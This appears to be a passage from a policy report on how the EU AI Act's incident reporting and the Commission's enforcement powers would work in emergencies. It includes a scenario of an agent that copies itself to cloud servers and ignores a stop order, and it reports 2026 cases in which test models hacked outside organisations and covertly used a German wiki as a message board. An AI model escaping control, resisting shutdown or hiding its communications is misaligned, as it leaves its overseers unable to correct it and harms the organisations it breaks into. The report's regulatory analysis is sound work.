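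HERA, the Commission department that prepares for health emergencies, works on the supply of vaccines, antidotes and other medical countermeasures. The provider's logs may show which pathogen the user chose, and HERA could then check whether Europe has enough of the right treatment. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, so the two can discuss the incident without an outside body's approval.

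The EWRS doesn't cover purely radiological or nuclear threats. Governments report those through ECURIE, a separate system under the Euratom Treaty. An official would therefore need different contacts for a report about a radioactive device and a report about a virus.

### Deaths linked to a chatbot

Suppose three people, in Greece, Denmark and Ireland, kill themselves after months of conversation with the same chatbot. Each country's police investigate one suicide. A family may find the conversations on a phone, but nobody in Greece has reason to ask about a death in Denmark.

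The provider may be the first to see the connection, and the AI Office may be the first public body to learn of it, through the provider's report. If the provider developed both the chatbot and the model, the Office also supervises the chatbot and can order corrections if it breaches the Act. The provider can act sooner by changing how the chatbot responds to users who mention suicide or by switching the chatbot off.

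The EWRS is a poor fit here. The health-threat regulation covers hazards of biological, chemical, environmental or unknown origin, and a conversation with a chatbot is none of these. A cluster of unexplained deaths might count as a threat of unknown origin, but not once an incident report had explained them. If the chatbot had recommended a lethal dose of a medicine, someone could call the threat chemical, but it would be hard to argue that the medicine was spreading across borders.

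In exceptional emergencies, the regulation still lets a Member State or the Commission ask the Health Security Committee to coordinate the response to a threat outside the usual categories. They can do so only if they consider that earlier public health measures have proved insufficient.

The AI Office could still contact the national public health agencies. These agencies can't order the provider to change the chatbot, but they can alert doctors, schools and crisis lines, and ask whether anyone has seen similar cases. They also know how to word a public warning about suicide, and careless publicity can lead to more deaths. The police and prosecutors in the three countries could preserve the victims' phones and compare the conversations. To do this, they would need to know about one another's cases, and the Office could tell them without sending the provider's full report.

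A chatbot that its maker intends for medical use may be a medical device. If it is, the maker has to report serious incidents to national device authorities under separate rules, and those authorities can restrict or withdraw the device. A general chatbot doesn't become a medical device just because people ask it about their health, so the device rules may not cover the product that most people use.

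### Breaches of fundamental rights

An AI model can also harm people by treating them unlawfully, for example by giving women systematically worse career advice than men. Article 3(49) has no severity threshold for breaches of fundamental rights, but the Commission has proposed one for high-risk systems. Under its draft guidance, providers would have to report only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The guidance doesn't apply to Article 55, but a model provider could easily use the same test to decide whether to report.

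Equality bodies, ombudsmen and data protection authorities are the natural recipients of such a report. Article 77 of the Act gives powers to the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights in relation to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment. Under the July 2026 amendments, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these bodies can ask a market surveillance authority for information, and the authority must get it from the company if necessary. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether a breach occurred, the bodies can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system.

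This is the only channel in this group that the AI Act itself creates, and the Act also contains duties to inform these bodies. How far those duties help depends on the kind of system:

- For high-risk systems, a market surveillance authority that receives a report of a rights breach must inform the rights bodies. The same rule applies, with the necessary changes, to the AI Office for high-risk systems that it supervises. In practice this starts in December 2027.
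- For any AI system, a market surveillance authority that finds a risk to fundamental rights while evaluating the system under Article 79 must inform the rights bodies and cooperate with them. This can already happen, but only after the authority has begun to investigate.
- For Article 55 reports on models, the AI Office has no express duty to inform the rights bodies, and Article 77 gives them no express right to demand the report from the Office.

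If the chatbot in the career example belongs to the model's provider, an equality body may therefore learn of the problem from a complainant long before it hears from the AI Office.

How a rights body can respond depends on its other powers. Most equality bodies investigate, advise victims and help them in court, and some can issue binding decisions. Data protection authorities can order a company to stop processing personal data. In March 2023 the Italian authority issued such an order against OpenAI, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. The AI Office's exclusive role doesn't prevent such orders, because that role covers only duties under the AI Act. So a national data protection authority may be able to stop a chatbot that the country's AI authority can't act against, if the harm also involves a breach of data protection law.

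### A model outside its developer's control

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to finish a software project. The agent opens accounts with two cloud companies, moves its work there and keeps going after the company tells it to stop. It doesn't break into anything or hurt anyone.

This looks like an early example of loss of control, one of the risks that providers should take most seriously under the Code. But it causes none of the four harms in the Act, so it isn't a serious incident. Signatories may still have to report it if the model has copied its own weights to the new servers, because the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches also covers models that exfiltrate themselves. If the agent is only sending requests to a model that still runs on the provider's machines, there may be nothing to report.

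Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, places a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and a wiki below the Act's threshold. A provider can still report such an incident to the AI Office voluntarily, and Hennis suggests in another article that OpenAI filed a report that the Act may not have required. Voluntary reports are valuable here, but the provider has to notice the behaviour first. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

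If the agent runs its own copy of the model, the cloud companies have to find it and shut down the servers, as they would with a stolen copy. A CSIRT could help trace it, and the police could act if the agent had used stolen money or false identities. None of them has a general mandate to deal with a model merely because nobody controls it, and the EU has no specialised alert system for such cases.

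*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a pilot study focused on the UK. The researchers wrote scenarios for several kinds of AI crisis and rated the capabilities a government would need in each. Existing institutions could handle part of a biological or cyber crisis, but were much less ready for a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated had no substitute, so the whole response could fail if one was missing. The researchers call the numbers illustrative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Still, the pattern fits the EU, which has dedicated networks for health and cyber threats but none for loss of control.

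### The general crisis channels

ARGUS may be the best available channel for an incident that no specialised system covers. The Council of the European Union describes it as the Commission's "general rapid alert system", and it isn't limited to one type of threat. The AI Office can use it to reach the departments for health, civil protection, home affairs and energy at the same time. In a major crisis, the Commission can also use it to convene senior officials from the departments concerned. ARGUS doesn't give the departments any new powers over companies, and it is internal to the Commission, so somebody still has to warn the Member States.

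The Council's IPCR arrangement brings in the governments and can be used for crises other than cyberattacks. The Council presidency activated it for COVID-19 in early 2020, first to share information and then in full. While it is active, Commission departments and the EU's diplomatic service write the situation reports that governments rely on. The AI Office could contribute what it knows about a model to those reports, whether the crisis involves a virus, a series of deaths or a runaway agent.

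It is hard to decide when an AI incident is serious enough to activate the IPCR. A pandemic or flood causes visible harm, but a model running on rented servers may cause none until it is too late to contain. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends that governments include AI in their national emergency mechanisms and define in advance which conditions activate emergency powers. In the EU, the presidency would have to judge each case as it arose, probably on the Commission's advice. Activating the IPCR would let ministers agree on a common response, but any order to a cloud company or a hospital would still have to come from an authority with the power to give it.

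## What the Commission can order a model provider to do

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's duties on model providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to ask providers for information, examine their models and request measures up to withdrawing a model from the EU market. The Act uses the word "request" for all of these, but they are orders in practice because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

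### Requests for information

*Article 91* of the AI Act allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires, and for any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A lawyer may answer on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. The first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

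Article 91 sets no minimum deadline, so in an emergency the Commission could ask for an answer within hours. A provider that needs longer can ask for an extension before the deadline expires. It has to give reasons, and the Commission considers whether the delay would harm its investigation.

The purpose of the request matters more, because the AI Office must need the information to assess the provider's compliance. Suppose the Office wants to know which other hospitals an attacker asked a model about, so that someone can warn them. It can't request the names just to give a warning, but it can request them to check whether the provider's incident report was complete, since Article 55 requires providers to report relevant information about serious incidents. Article 78(4) should then allow the Office to pass on a warning. If nobody has been harmed yet and the provider had nothing to report,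 the Office would have to connect its question to another duty, such as the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

### Examining the model

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance if the answers to an information request were insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The second ground suits urgent cases better because the Office doesn't have to send an information request first. In both cases, the Office must consult the AI Board. Article 92 doesn't require a meeting, so the Office could presumably consult the Board's members in writing within a day or two.

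*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission's decision to specify what access the provider must give and by when. That access can include the source code, the weights, the servers that run the model and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. The Commission can ask for everything the provider's own employees can see. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

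AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the access rules in the Commission's March 2026 draft. According to PPC Land (2026), it argued that employkeyed access was an inconsistent standard because employees' access varies from company to company. It also complained that providers couldn't contest the terms before having to comply. The final text keeps employee-level access but requires it to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, which is close to the wording the association had proposed. The regulation contains no special procedure for contesting the terms beforehand.

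The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It normally has to publish a call for applications, but it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or choose from a standing list if it has one. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it can make qualified experts harder to appoint, because few people can test the most advanced models and many of them learned how by working with the companies that make them.

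Some evaluations are quick. If the AI Office knows which question led a chatbot to recommend a lethal dose, an official can put the same question to the model in an afternoon. The Code of Practice lets the provider leave such inputs out until its final report, so the Office may have to ask for them. Other evaluations, such as testing whether a model would give real help with a biological weapon, could take weeks.

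### Changing, restricting or withdrawing the model

The European Commission's *Article 93* covers three kinds of measure, all of which the Commission may request only "where necessary and appropriate":

- (a) steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and the representatives that companies from outside the EU must appoint;
- (b) measures to mitigate a systemic risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has led to a serious and substantiated concern about such a risk at EU level;
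- (c) restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Point (a) leaves out Article 55, probably because point (b) was meant to deal with systemic risk. The Commission therefore can't use point (a) to make a provider submit a missing incident report. But it can ask for the same facts under Article 91 and fine the provider for breaching Article 55.

Point (c) has no separate conditions. Read literally, Article 93 allows the Commission to have a model withdrawn without evaluating it, but requires an evaluation before the Commission can request a milder safeguard. A court might not accept a withdrawal without an evaluation. EU measures have to be proportionate, so the Commission would need to show that nothing milder would have worked, which is difficult if it hasn't examined the model.

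During an attack, the most useful instructions are often much smaller, such as closing an account, preserving the logs or telephoning a hospital. Article 93 doesn't mention any of these. They might count as mitigation measures, but only after an evaluation and only if the risk is systemic, and the risk from one criminal's account usually isn't. The AI Office can still ask for them, and most providers would likely agree, but the Office probably couldn't fine one that refused.

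Before the Commission requests a measure, the provider has the same procedural rights as companies under the EU's general market surveillance law, according to Recital 164 of the Act (in Springlex's unofficial copy). That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and normally to give the company at least 10 working days to respond first. If the matter is too urgent for a hearing, the authority can act without one, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

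The provider can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend a decision, but the court can suspend it on request.

### Dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before using any of these powers. The dialogue is optional, so a provider can't insist on it to gain time. If, during a dialogue about measures, the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

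Commitments could be the quickest formal way to deal with an incident, because the Commission doesn't have to prove a breach. A provider might promise to block a dangerous type of request until the Office has tested a permanent fix. If the provider breaks the promise, the Commission can reopen its proceedings. But Article 101 doesn't expressly list breaking a commitment as a ground for a fine. To be safe, the Commission would probably have to prove a breach of the Act or request the same measure under Article 93 before fining the provider.

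Most contact between the Office and providers is less formal than this. The AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It held these dialogues in the year before it had enforcement powers, and it planned to continue and perhaps intensify them afterwards. It may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

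### Fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- infringes the provisions of the Act that apply to it;
- fails to comply with an information request, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- refuses access for an evaluation.

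The maximum fine in each case is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The March draft had set the minimum at 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The provider can also see the evidence, though some of it only through outside lawyers and experts, who may not pass it on. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts the period, up to a normal limit of ten years. The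 Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The rules on evidence could make victims hesitate to help. Anyone who volunteers documents for the proceedings, such as a hospital sending its network logs, accepts that the provider's outside advisers may see them.

It is also unclear whether the Commission can charge a provider for each day it refuses to comply, which would put more pressure on the provider during an emergency. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules on setting the amount, and the Implementing Regulation mentions them in its rules on limitation periods. But the sentence in Article 101 that gives the Commission its power refers only to fines.

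### Models from before August 2025

Article 111 of the Act gives providers of these older models until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Commission can hardly fine a provider before then for failing to report an incident with one of them. PPC Land wrote that the full enforcement powers would not apply to older models until August 2027. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises providers to work out which of their models are already subject to enforcement and to document their reasoning.

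The Commission's power is less certain if an older model turns out to be dangerous. Article 93(1)(c) doesn't require an infringement, so the Commission could argue that it can already have the model withdrawn. The provider would reply that the EU gave it two years to adapt and can't take its product off the market in the meantime.

The three models that the Code's drafters gave as examples in July 2025 (o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were all released before the cut-off. Their developers have since released stronger models, so the transition period mainly affects incidents in products that still run on older ones.

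### Interim measures for urgent cases

The March draft allowed the Commission to order interim measures in urgent cases, and the final text keeps this power. Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation requires an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It also requires a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, so the Commission gained this power eight days after its others.

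Interim measures require an apparent infringement, so the Commission cannot use them in every emergency. A provider may have tested its model carefully and reported on time, and still find that criminals are using the model in a way nobody foresaw. The Commission then has no apparent breach on which to base an interim measure, however urgent the danger. Article 5(3) also applies only "before opening proceedings" that could lead to a fine. If the danger grows after the Commission has opened a case, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead or argue that the new danger involves a separate infringement.

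The legal basis is also open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. Neither article mentions interim measures, and the regulation's recitals don't explain them. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, expressly allows the Commission to order interim measures. A provider could argue that the Commission has used procedural rules to give itself a power that the legislators didn't grant. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that Article 5(3) only sets out how to do so quickly. That answer is plausible, but it would be stronger if the Commission had cited Article 93 as a legal basis.

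Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine. The Commission could fine the provider for the underlying infringement, or request the same measure under Article 93 and fine the provider if it doesn't comply. A careful official might therefore use Article 93 from the start, since the hearing it requires can also be delayed in an urgent case.

| Step | Minimum time for the provider to respond | Express fine for refusal |
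|---|---|---|
| Information request | None set | Yes |
| Access to the model | None set in the rules on access | Yes |
| Measure under Article 93 | 10 working days, unless too urgent | Yes |
| Interim measure | 10 working days, unless too urgent | No |
| Fine | 21 days after the preliminary findings | Not applicable |

If the AI Office concluded on Monday 1 March 2027 that a chatbot was recommending lethal doses of a medicine, and the provider disagreed, the Commission could notify the provider that day, hold the normal hearing, and order a withdrawal on about 16 March at the earliest. If it skipped the hearing, it could legally order the withdrawal on 1 March, but it would still have to assemble its evidence and write a decision that could withstand a court challenge, which would probably take days. If the provider ignored the order, a fine would take at least several more weeks.

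### What a withdrawal order would stop

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Under Article 3, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means getting it back from the companies that use it or disabling it. For a model, recall would presumably mean cutting off companies that have already built it into their products. The market is always the EU's. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency, making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity.

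A provider therefore can't avoid an order by keeping its servers outside the EU. If a model runs in Virginia and customers in Lyon pay to use it, the Commission can order the provider to stop supplying them. But the model would keep running for everyone else. A criminal in Brazil could still use it to attack a hospital in Kraków, and so could one in Kraków who disguises his location. Meanwhile, the hospital's security team might lose a tool it was using to find the intruder. It would be much more effective for the provider to close the criminal's account or block that kind of attack for all its customers. If the provider won't do this, the cloud company that hosts the model is technically able to shut it down, but that would cut off every other user too.

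The Commission can't order a provider to withdraw an unreleased model, because the model isn't on the market. It may be able to prevent the release, but the model could keep running in the provider's own data centre. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. So the Commission could know about a dangerous model, and perhaps examine it, without a clear power to have it switched off. The provider can stop the model itself, and so can a cloud company if the model runs on machines rented from it.

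It can be hard to tell when a model has been placed on the market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this includes cases where a provider builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not those of systemic-risk models. A company whose engineers in Paris use a new model as a coding assistant may therefore have placed it on the market already. The rule is harder to apply to a model that escapes from a test in California, because nobody has put it into service in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the question of whether the Act covers such models.

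A provider can't delete copies of a model's weights from other people's computers, whether a thief took the weights or the provider published them for anyone to download. If the provider published them, it can still remove the file from its own website. A thief who sells access to a stolen model in the EU might count as a provider, but the Commission would have to find him before it could give him orders. Websites that host the file can take it down, and companies that rent out computers can shut down the copies they find, but nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

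Whether a provider can stop an agent already running on other machines depends mainly on where the agent's model runs. Many agents are fairly simple programs that send each step to a model on the provider's servers and carry out the reply. The provider can stop such an agent by refusing its requests, unless the agent can switch to another company's model. If the agent runs its own copy of the model, the owners of the machines have to stop it. The European Commission considers that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents, but this doesn't give it control over other people's computers.

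Stopping the model may not end the harm either. An agent that has broken into a hospital's network may have created new accounts, copied passwords or scheduled a program to delete the backups, and that program will run even if the provider switches off the model first. Only the hospital can remove it, with help from its CSIRT or a security company, and they will need the provider's logs to know what to look for. The provider can send those logs directly, which would help the hospital far more than withdrawing the model.

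### Whether the powers suit an emergency

Christoph calls the powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI. When a journalist asked in September 2026 about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes a recall as the Act's sharpest tool and notes that the Commission had not previously raised it in public in connection with specific incidents. The Chinese news outlet Yicai reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, has urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, which implies that the powers are adequate and the Office is too cautious.

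Much of the evidence suggests that the powers suit compliance work better than emergencies, though no prominent commentator appears to have argued this at length. The AI Office prefers dialogue. Even Christoph, who stresses how strong the powers are, doubts that the small unit responsible has enough people to use them. He points out that the Commission imposed no fines in the first year of its early cases under the Digital Services Act, although he thinks those cases still made the platforms take their duties more seriously. The Implementing Regulation is also written with a court case in mind. Documents sent to the Commission need a qualified electronic signature, and the Commission treats a document as not received if it can't verify the signature.

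The regulation lets the Commission decide how a provider should share information in real time or close to it, which could help during an incident. For example, the Office might use this to check whether a safeguard was working instead of waiting for the next four-weekly report. But somebody would have to watch the data, and the Office would still depend on the provider to act on what the data showed.

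The compliance view is more convincing for attacks and runaway agents, where hours matter and the provider usually wants to stop the harm. A formal order could make more difference when the provider disagrees that there is a problem. A company that believes its chatbot is safe may keep selling it in Europe for months while people come to harm. The Commission can examine the model, establish who is right and have the product withdrawn. A two-week delay would be harmful, but the order would still be useful. The threat of an order may work sooner, because a company that could lose its European customers has good reason to take a call from the AI Office the same evening.

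## The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026

The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year before the public could see how it worked. In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had got into other organisations' computers, and more such cases became public in September. No criminal was directing these models. The company that might have to report an incident had also run the test that went wrong, so it had the best evidence of what had happened but also a reason to be careful about what it wrote.

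### July: Hugging Face and Anthropic

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of its production systems and stole internal credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agent it was, and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI said models it was testing were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

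Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own, before it knew which company to call. Its staff asked leading AI models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked work on malware, so the staff ran a Chinese model on their own machines instead. A provider can sometimes relax its safeguards for a defender it trusts. An official with contacts at the providers might therefore have helped, even without the power to give orders.

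On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission "bilaterally" before their incidents became public, according to the news article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. In OpenAI's case, this probably means before its own announcement on 21 July, not before Hugging Face's on 16 July. GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, also records that OpenAI notified EU authorities. Neither source gives the date of OpenAI's notification.

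The AI Office was in contact with OpenAI, but outsiders couldn't see this. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a complaint from the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, that Europe's response "has been silence". The complaint was unfair if it meant that officials were idle. But the Alliance's members include the kind of company that might keep its models on Hugging Face, and such a company couldn't learn from private talks in Brussels whether its data was safe. Hugging Face itself was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' datasets. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) later stated that no customer data was stolen.

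On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, as McNeil reported. The Commission already knew, if the official's statement that day was accurate. It is unclear whether Anthropic also filed a formal incident report. Only a formal report commits the company to the follow-up reports in the Code of Practice.

### August: the first requests for information

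The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. Three days later, two OpenAI employees spent forty minutes at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, explaining how the Hugging Face intrusion had happened. The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August. The Office may have had the technical details since July, but if OpenAI's notification was brief, the conference audience could have known more than the Office for almost three weeks.

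The letters of 24 August were called "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include incident reporting. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, more than 30 providers received a request, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission did not publish the full list of recipients.

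Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, described the questions in two speeches in October. They covered three subjects, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*:

- security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of;
- evaluation of the models by outsiders;
- how the companies monitor the use of their models.

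These questions make sense for a regulator that wants to prevent another escape, but they are less useful for dealing with the last one because none of the three subjects covers whom a company warned or should have warned.

It is unclear how much the August letters concerned the July incidents. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Those requests sound more specific than a letter to over 30 companies. The two companies may have received extra questions in August, or separate letters later. Either way, the Office needed more information than they had volunteered, even though one of them had filed what the press described as an incident report.

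### September: the German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents used DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers, as a message board and left about 18,000 messages there. Outside researchers published the story on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

When asked about the wiki on 7 September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said, "We have indeed received an incident report," according to *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), an AFP story published by The Star. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* also reported that the incident report concerned the wiki. Regnier would not say when it had arrived. He said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had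 to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated the opposite, that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. None of the quotations from Regnier specifies which incident the report was about, so he might have meant the report on Hugging Face. But he was answering questions about the wiki, and both Reuters and AFP understood him to mean the wiki. The confirmation Euractiv had from a Commission spokesperson was about a different incident. A report on the wiki incident therefore probably exists, and the Commission could easily confirm whether it does.

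The date of that report matters because the Act requires reports without undue delay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Reuters had established that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything in public. If the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches applied, OpenAI would have missed it unless it filed the report well before the public heard of the incident. The 15-day deadline for other serious harm could also have passed. But a takeover of a dormant wiki may have no deadline at all, since nobody stole anything and no one has shown measurable harm.

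Internally, OpenAI treated the Hugging Face incident as a security incident, for which companies have well-practised procedures. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, it treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that the models had behaved in ways their developers didn't intend. How a company classifies an incident can determine who hears about it. A security team has contacts at other companies' security teams and lawyers who know the reporting deadlines, whereas researchers who study misalignment may regard the same incident as an interesting result to write up later.

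### RubyGems and Google

The Commission's confirmation to Euractiv concerned an incident involving RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software components. Independent researchers wrote in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The Commission's spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

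Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incidents" fairly narrowly and reporting only the worst case. That inference depends on the wiki. If OpenAI did report an incident that harmed nobody, it was reporting more than the Act requires, and its silence about RubyGems would need another explanation, perhaps that it didn't believe the researchers' account.

Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. It is unclear whether Google told the AI Office.

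OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September, along with further, previously undisclosed cases. The framework is meant to make reporting faster, but it is a company policy, so OpenAI can change it at any time.

### October and November: more questions

On 9 October Virkkunen met the Scientific Panel. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the experts said that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices. This raised concerns that many incidents might go unreported. The German wiki and RubyGems incidents both support that concern, since outside researchers brought them to public attention.

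In its 14 October report, Euronews called the cases the first test of the limits of the EU's AI rules. The report mentioned requests for information but no finding that either company had broken the law.

In November, four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. Some of the answers should have been in the original reports, because the first report under the Code is supposed to describe the harm and the victims. The Commission may have been checking information it already had, or the earlier answers may have lacked detail. The question about the number of incidents suggests that officials no longer trusted the public list to be complete.

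As of 24 November, the Commission was still gathering information, according to Uuk. Several civil society groups, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, had asked EU leaders in an open letter to make sure the requests were followed by stronger steps, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. No evaluation, order or fine over these incidents appears to have become public by early December. That is slow if the aim was to protect other possible victims, but not unusual for a legal investigation that began in late August.

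Virkkunen has said that incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion are often international and likely to recur. If so, the Commission will probably receive the next report before it has finished handling the current ones.

### Who else was told

The AI Office and law enforcement are the only public bodies in these accounts that clearly received information directly from the companies. OpenAI has said it works with dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide. Some could be national authorities in the EU, but the statement doesn't name any.

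| Incident | Documented | Disputed or denied | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face told law enforcement. OpenAI told the AI Office. | Whether OpenAI had to report | When OpenAI told the Office, and what it wrote |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Anthropic told the Commission before going public, according to a Commission official. | Whether the Act covers such tests | Whether Anthropic filed a formal report |
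| German wiki | The Commission said it had received a report, according to Reuters and AFP. | Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. | When the report arrived, and under which provision |
| RubyGems | The AI Office knew of it and was in contact with OpenAI. | The Commission said there was no formal report. OpenAI could not confirm the attempted exploit. | Whether OpenAI told the Office before the researchers did |

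It is also unclear whether the AI Office passed anything about these incidents to ENISA, a CSIRT, the French or German cybersecurity agency, or any national AI authority, or whether the companies or victims told any of these bodies directly. The reports by Reuters, AFP and Euractiv mention only the Commission and its AI Office as recipients. That is weak evidence that no other body was told, because the journalists were asking about the AI Act and cybersecurity agencies rarely announce what they have been told.

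The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had an interest in the intrusion because Hugging Face has French founders and an office in Paris. If NIS2 covers the company's European business, Hugging Face may also have had to send a CSIRT or supervisor an early warning within 24 hours. The wiki was in German, so Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was a natural contact, although the operator of a dormant wiki is unlikely to have reporting duties. Germany's Federal Network Agency had been the country's central AI authority for only about five weeks when the wiki story broke.

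All of these agencies could learn about the incidents from the news, as members of the European Parliament had to. From 16 July, a French official could read that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, and from 21 July that OpenAI's models were responsible. But news stories don't normally include the technical traces another organisation would need to check whether the same agents had accessed its systems. OpenAI had the agents' logs, and Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 records of what they did.

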